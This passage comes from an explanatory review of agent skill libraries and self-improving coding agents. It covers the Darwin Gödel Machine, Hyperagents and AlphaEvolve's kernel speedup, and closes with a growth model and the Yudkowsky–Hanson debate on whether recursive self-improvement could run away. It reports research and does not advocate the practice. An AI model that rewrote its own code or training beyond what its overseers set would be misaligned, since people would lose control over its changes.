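| Curated skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Curated skills, free choice | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| Curated skills mixed with similar ones | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Search, with the curated skills in the collection | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Search, without the curated skills | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

Claude scored 20 points higher when told to load every curated skill than when it had no skills. It lost about 12 of those 20 points when it had to choose from a handful of skills, some of them irrelevant, without any searching. It loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when it had only those to choose from, and in 31% when the researchers mixed in others. It lost roughly three more points when it had to search the whole collection. For Claude, at least, choosing from a short list was a bigger problem than the size of the collection.

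Loading more skills doesn't always improve a model's score. The third model, Kimi K2.5, loaded at least one curated skill in 86% of runs, compared with Claude's 62%, but telling it to load them all didn't raise its score.

The last stage tests whether skills written for other tasks help, rather than how well the models search, because the researchers had removed the curated skills. Claude kept a three-point gain, while Qwen and Kimi did slightly worse than with no skills, probably because they spent effort on instructions that didn't fit.

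A large general collection can still be useful. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that nobody had written skills for, searching the collection raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%. Qwen's score barely changed.

### Better ways to search

How the agent searches for skills makes a large difference. When Liu and colleagues used the task description as a single query, the top five results contained 47% of the curated skills on average. When Claude could try several queries and read the results before choosing, the share rose to 65.5%. With keyword search alone, the share was only 27%, probably because people describe the same procedure in different words.

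The agent can also rewrite the skills it finds. In one version, it tried the task, judged its own attempt, and combined the useful parts of several skills into a new one before starting again. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills, but made no real difference when it didn't, so rewriting seems to need good skills to start from. Part of the gain may also come from the extra attempt at the task, because the researchers didn't give the same computation to an agent without skills.

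Another remedy is to sort the skills into groups, so that the agent picks a group first and then a skill within it. Xiaoxiao Li tested this with up to 120 skills in groups of three. In the larger libraries, grouping raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

These gains are hard to interpret because the three skills in each group were near-synonyms. Choosing the right group is what would matter in practice, and most of the measured errors may have been harmless choices between synonyms. In the paper's example prompt, the "correct" skill is the first of the three, so a model that always took the first entry would have gotten it right.

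A graph can store information that groups can't, such as which skills depend on which others. If an agent retrieves `get_postcode`, the graph can also supply `find_place`, which it depends on, even if the description of `find_place` doesn't match the request. Yubo Li's survey describes one such system, Graph of Skills, which maintained performance with libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills while using fewer tokens.

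### Merging and retiring skills

The other approach is to keep the library small. Many skills can be removed without making results worse, at least for a given kind of work. The survey reports a test of 49 public software engineering skills in which 39 made no difference and three made results worse. On average, the skills raised the pass rate by 1.2%.

Some systems limit the library's growth from the start. DreamProver keeps fewer than 100 lemmas per area, and SCAFFOLD merges near-copies every two rounds. Researchers tested two of the surveyed systems with and without such maintenance.

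AutoRefine, which turns an agent's past runs into reusable skills, regularly merges similar skills and deletes those of little use. On travel-planning tasks, it passed 35.6% with this maintenance and 31.1% without it. Without maintenance, the library also grew to several times the size, and the share of skills in use fell from 71% to 8%.

SkillOps stores each skill with what it needs before it can run, what it produces, and how to check the result. It also records which skills depend on each other, which are redundant, and which could replace one another, and uses these links to find problems in the library. On the household game ALFWorld, it completed 79.5% of tasks with maintenance and 71.9% without it. Adding SkillOps to other systems that rely heavily on retrieval produced much smaller gains, between 0.7 and 2.9 points, so the benefit of maintenance apparently depends a lot on the rest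 of the system.

Selm also changes its library over time. Adding five skills didn't change how often its agent selected the right skill. Later additions and removals together raised selection accuracy from 17.5% to 30.0%, though the agent still chose wrongly most of the time. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the removals.

Deleting skills also has risks. A skill that an agent has not used for months may be the only one it has for a yearly tax return. If other skills call the deleted one, they stop working. A rule based only on how often the agent uses a skill would not prevent either problem, so a system also needs to record what each skill is for and which other skills depend on it.

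### Is the limit in libraries or in search?

Most of the evidence suggests that the difficulty lies in finding and choosing the right skills. With no skills added to the library, Claude did much better when told to load the curated skills, and DeepSeek opened the right skill twice as often in a different scaffold.

Tests of search alone also suggest that much larger libraries are workable. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes a system that searches for the right skills in collections of 1,000 to 79,141. The cost per search hardly rose as the collection grew. When the small model GPT-5.4 mini did the searching, results got worse only at 50,000 skills and above. The test used only 75 requests. It also didn't include carrying out the tasks, so it can't show whether an agent would have used the skills well.

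*SkillCoach* (2026) adds up to 50,000 irrelevant skills to a library to find the point at which each model starts to choose skills badly. One model, Kimi K2.6, already chose poorly with no irrelevant skills, so library size can't be the only reason for its later mistakes.

These results make a fixed limit of around 100 skills unlikely. The curve that suggests such a limit comes from two older models that had to choose from a single flat list full of near-duplicates. But an agent's own library may be closer to that list than to a random sample of public skills, because agents tend to save the same routine repeatedly, as SCAFFOLD did when its library wasn't tidied.

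Better search would still leave some limits. It can't find a skill that nobody has written, and Claude failed almost 45% of the tasks even when it was told to load every curated skill.

Skills can compound only if the agent finds its earlier ones while writing a new one. If it has saved `find_place` but doesn't open it while working on `get_postcode`, it has to work out the search again and will probably save a second copy. That copy makes it harder to choose the right skill next time, so a poorly kept library could slow its own growth. None of the experiments on library size tested this, because they all measured how well agents use skills, not how easily they learn new ones.

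## What happens when the tools improve the tool-maker?

Some researchers have let agents rewrite the program that makes their tools, not just save new skills. These agents become better at improving themselves, but none of the experiments shows that improvement speeding up. When Google used code written by an AI to help train the model that AI runs on, training took about 1% less time.

A tool like `find_place` helps an agent with its tasks. It also made `get_postcode` easier to write, but it wouldn't help write a function that compares prices. Suppose the agent writes `check_tool`, which tests each new function on ten different pages before the agent saves it. No user asks for this, but it makes every later function more reliable, including the next version of `check_tool`. Runaway growth needs tools of this sort, because tools that only help with tasks let the agent do more without making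 new tools any easier to make.

Most of the systems covered so far keep the tool-making process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) makes this point about Voyager, which adds skills but never rewrites the machinery that produces them. (Skill∞ is an exception, since it revises its own instructions for improving skills.)

A better product is also easily mistaken for a better agent. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that a passing test shows only that the current program works. Showing that the agent has improved takes something like a reset test on new tasks.

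### How fast could the loop run?

A simple equation covers the main possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the agent's ability, t counts rounds of improvement, and k sets the speed at the start. The exponent r measures how strongly ability feeds its own growth. If r = 0, the agent gains the same amount every round regardless of its ability, which is plain accumulation. Any r above 0 means compounding. If r = 0.5, each doubling of ability takes longer than the one before. If r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, as with compound interest. Growth is explosive only if r is above 1, when each doubling takes less time than the last.

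If A starts at 1, the solution is e^(kt) for r = 1, and otherwise

A(t) = (1 + (1 − r)kt)^(1/(1 − r)).

The table shows the results for k = 0.1, along with a curve that starts at the same speed and levels off at a ceiling of 4 (dA/dt = 0.133A(1 − A/4)).

| After round | Levels off at 4 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
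| 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

With r = 1.5, ability grows a hundredfold between rounds 10 and 19, and the formula reaches infinity at round 20. A real system would run out of something first, such as computing power or problems to learn from.

A few rounds of data are rarely enough to distinguish these curves. Suppose A = 1 means solving 20% of a 50-problem test. After five rounds, the four agents would score between 31% and 36%, but chance alone typically moves a score on a test that small by six or seven points. The curve with a ceiling is even harder to detect. It stays within about 1% of the r = 0.5 curve for ten rounds, then soon levels off while the r = 0.5 curve keeps rising indefinitely.

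### Tools that last for one issue

The loop is shortest in *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where the agent builds tools while it works on a single software issue, such as a bug report, and discards them afterwards. It starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is the command line. The prompt includes instructions for writing tools as scripts. After every step, the agent receives a message telling it to consider whether a new tool would help.

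In one case, the agent wrote an editing script that warns when the text it should replace isn't in the file. The standard command `sed` reports success even then, so an agent that relies on it may treat a bug as fixed when nothing has changed. For another issue, the agent wrote a reader for MARC files, a library catalogue format, so that it could inspect the test data.

Xia and colleagues tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects:

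| Model | Issues solved without own tools | With own tools | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and they cost little. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 issues, the agent solved 45.8% with Claude. The best published result with the same model was 43.6%, from a scaffold of almost 7,000 lines with human-written editing and viewing tools. So an agent can now make basic tools for itself that work about as well as human-written ones.

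It's less clear that the tools themselves caused the gains. In a smaller test on 50 issues, Claude solved 62% without making tools and 76% with the full system. When the researchers removed the message after each step, the agent still made almost as many tools (2.9 per issue instead of 3.3) but solved only 64%. The message may lead to better tools, as Xia and colleagues believe. It may also help just by making the agent stop and think, but they didn't check this by giving the message to an agent that couldn't make tools.

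Their conclusion that stronger models benefit more holds on the 50-issue test, where GPT-5-mini lost two points and GPT-5 gained eight. But on all 500 issues, the four models gained between 3.2 and 4.8 points, with no clear trend. Tool-making can hurt very weak models. GPT-5-nano fell from 44% to 14% on the smaller test because it failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

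Live-SWE-agent starts every issue with no tools of its own, so it has no growth curve across issues. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later issues, which would make it a skill-library agent like those in earlier sections.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, went further and had a coding agent permanently rewrite its own scaffold. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that changes its own code only after proving the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead.

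The DGM starts with a simple agent that has a command line and a crude file editor. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. Every agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

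The system prefers parents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent with score α and n working offspring gets the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring therefore gets a weight of 0.5. With four offspring, its weight falls to 0.1, about twice that of an agent with no offspring that solves 20%. This keeps the search from repeatedly modifying the current best agent. It helped in the main run, where the best agent's ancestors included two that did worse than their own parents.

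After 80 rounds, the best agent could view files by line and replace specific pieces of text. The DGM also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. The table compares the full system with versions that lack one part. (Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages.)

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
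| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The third row is the most informative. In that version, the starting agent makes all the changes, so the agents get better at coding but the agent changing them never improves. This version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. So most of the improvement came from ordinary trial and error, and roughly 40% may have come from the agent getting better at changing itself.

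A more direct measure of that ability is the share of new agents that could still edit code. It was 51% in the full system (about 41 of 80 agents) and 33% when the starting agent made every change (about 26 of 80).

The comparison isn't matched for cost, however. A DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while each of the main comparison runs cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth the higher price. Their records show that gains tapered off quickly when the starting agent made every change, but nobody has run that version on a $22,000 budget. Some of the improvement may also come from extra computation, since the DGM learned to make several attempts at each task.

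The changes partly carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of issues with the starting agent and 59.5% with the agent from the SWE-bench run. The agent from the Polyglot run raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, although it had doubled the score of the model it was developed for.

The published curve doesn't show r. It plots the best score so far, which can't fall and, like any test score, has a maximum. The researchers leave open whether a longer run would keep improving.

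*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine among the DGM's successors. It judges an agent by its whole lineage rather than by its own score, since a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. In figures that Xia and colleagues collected, it reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench issues after 512 hours of computation, while the DGM reached 53.3% after 1,231 hours. The difference in score is only two issues, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time.

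### Rewriting the part that makes the changes

The DGM relies on the fact that its tasks and changes to its own scaffold both involve coding, so getting better at one should help with the other. An agent that learned to write better poetry would get no such benefit. People also wrote the step that decides what to change, and the agent can't edit it.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this limit. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent and itself. The underlying models stay frozen, as in the DGM, and in the main experiments people still set the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

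During the runs, the meta agents built tools much like `check_tool`. One added a performance tracker that records every agent's score and calculates whether recent scores are better than older ones. Another kept written notes. While working on an agent that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper, it recorded that version 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, and that version 64 was better balanced. It then planned to combine the two.

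The researchers directly measured whether the meta agent itself got better. They kept it fixed, gave it a task agent for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and let it produce 50 new versions of that agent. This work was new to the hyperagents, which had previously practised only on judging papers and designing rewards for training robots. The measure, which the researchers call imp@50, is the improvement from the first task agent to the best new version. The table shows the median of five runs.

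| What the researchers carried over from practice | Improvement after 50 versions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is the clearest evidence so far of an agent becoming a better tool-maker. The benefit came almost entirely from the meta agent and carried over to a subject that agent had never worked on. A DGM that people had adapted to the practice tasks produced agents that scored 0.00 on the same test.

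The rise from 0 to 0.63 somewhat overstates how much the system learned about grading mathematics. The first task agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from correcting the format. The practised meta agents were still evidently much better at finding and fixing such problems.

A longer run also erased most of the advantage. When Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, those with practice reached 0.64 and those without reached 0.61, a difference that chance could easily explain. Practice seems to have saved the hyperagents some early work rather than started a loop that keeps speeding up. Both groups may have been close to the limit for this task, since a human-designed grader scored 0.67.

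The researchers describe these results as compounding across runs, but say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. They could test for it by taking the meta agents from rounds 50, 100 and 150 of one run and measuring imp@50 for each on the same new task. If r is above 0, later meta agents should improve the task agent more. The differences between successive scores would show whether the effect was growing or fading. The published test compares only two points, before and after practice.

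### Code that speeds up training

Live-SWE-agent, the DGM and the hyperagents all leave the underlying model unchanged. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, has contributed to training the next model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the system in a white paper, *AlphaEvolve*.

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may be changed, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best earlier programs into a prompt and asks Google's Gemini models for changes. It runs each new program, scores it, and stores the promising ones for later prompts. It can also evolve the instructions in its own prompts, which is a small step towards improving the tool-maker. The scoring filters out the models' bad suggestions, but it limits the method to problems that a program can score.

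One of those problems came from Gemini's own training. Training a model involves multiplying huge tables of numbers. A program called a kernel splits these tables into blocks that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size of the blocks, which sped up the kernel by 23% on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres.

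The 23% kernel speedup shortens training by only 1% because most of the training time is spent elsewhere. If the kernel does 23% more work per second, it finishes the same work in 19% less time. For that to save 1% overall, the kernel must account for about 5% of training time. Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore shorten training by only about 5%.

This loop closes in principle, because AlphaEvolve works better with better models and cheaper training makes them easier to produce, but the effect is weak. If each generation of the model cut training time by another 1%, training would take about 70 generations to become twice as fast, and each generation would take as long as training a new model. Google has published individual gains rather than measurements across several generations, so nobody outside the company can check whether the gains are growing.

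The saving in researchers' time could matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve reduced the work on a kernel from several months of engineering to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of the same result gives the engineering time as weeks, so the exact saving is uncertain. The saving applies only to the search for better code. People still choose the problem, write the scoring function and decide whether to use the result.

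A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system was a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It had also found better rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data, in two days instead of months. These uses are impressive, but the company lists only successes, with no count of failed attempts or comparison with engineers who used other tools. An earlier success, removing unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, added little because Google's existing design software found the same improvement independently.

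Setting up the problem can also take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. As the search gets faster, preparing it takes up a larger share of the total time.

Zhou and colleagues classify AlphaEvolve's search as task solving rather than self-improvement because it changes a target program, not the agent. This classification is right for any single run. The search becomes part of a self-improvement loop only because Google uses some of its results to build the next model.

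### Will the loop run away?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the best-known case that an AI's self-improvement could take off. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks what return an AI gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He has compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads on average to m further improvements of the same size. If m is 0.5, one improvement produces a total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, counting the first. If m is 0.9, the total is 10. Once m reaches 1, the total has no limit. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would probably either fizzle out or take off, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

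On this view, an agent whose improving part is fixed should level off, as happened in the DGM experiment when the starting agent made every change. An agent that can edit its improving part might also level off, or it might start improving faster and faster, with little warning. The DGM results allow a very rough estimate of m. The gain was 19 points without feedback and 30 with it, and 19/(1 − m) = 30 gives m ≈ 0.37. For Polyglot, m is about 0.42. Both estimates are well below 1. The true value could be lower, because the full system cost twice as much, or higher, because the experiment may have ended too early, at 80 rounds.

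Yudkowsky could fairly reply that these experiments leave out the most important part, which is improving the model itself. A frozen model limits how much better scaffolds can help, just as a human brain limits how much better notebooks can help. If so, the fact that scaffolds level off is weak evidence about an AI that can improve its own training.

Hanson expects the gains to be spread across many tools and many makers. A team that improves its own tools still depends on thousands of tools from elsewhere, which others are improving at the same time. Hanson's example in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted to use better computer tools to build still better ones. Many of the laboratory's ideas spread around the world, but it didn't race ahead of everyone else.

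If Hanson is right, an agent should gain more from a new component made by others than from many rounds of work on itself. The SWE-bench results fit this well. The DGM reached 50% after 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later in 2025, mini-SWE-agent solved 70.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no self-improvement. The DGM's score comes from a subset of the issues, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. People had also already built some of the DGM's discoveries, such as better file editing, into other agents.

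This argument is weaker when the loop runs inside a large AI company, which makes its own models and chips and can keep its improvements secret. AlphaEvolve is closer to that case than the academic systems are.

Economists who model AI research tend to focus on bottlenecks. Research requires both thinking and experiments, and experiments use computing power. Suppose each takes up half the time of a project. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking would only double the speed. In the growth model, r may start high and then fall as experiments become the limit.

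These models depend mainly on how far better thinking can replace computing power, for instance by choosing more informative experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from data on four leading AI companies. With one version of their model, they found that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other. With another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found that companies need more of both. A runaway loop in software alone is much more plausible if the first version is right.

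The DGM's testing costs are an example of such a bottleneck. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench issues cost about $350. If the 41 working agents each took the full test and the other 39 took only the first ten tasks, testing cost around $16,600, or three quarters of the $22,000 total. Getting better at self-modification didn't reduce this cost and probably increased it, because more of the new agents worked well enough to need the full test.
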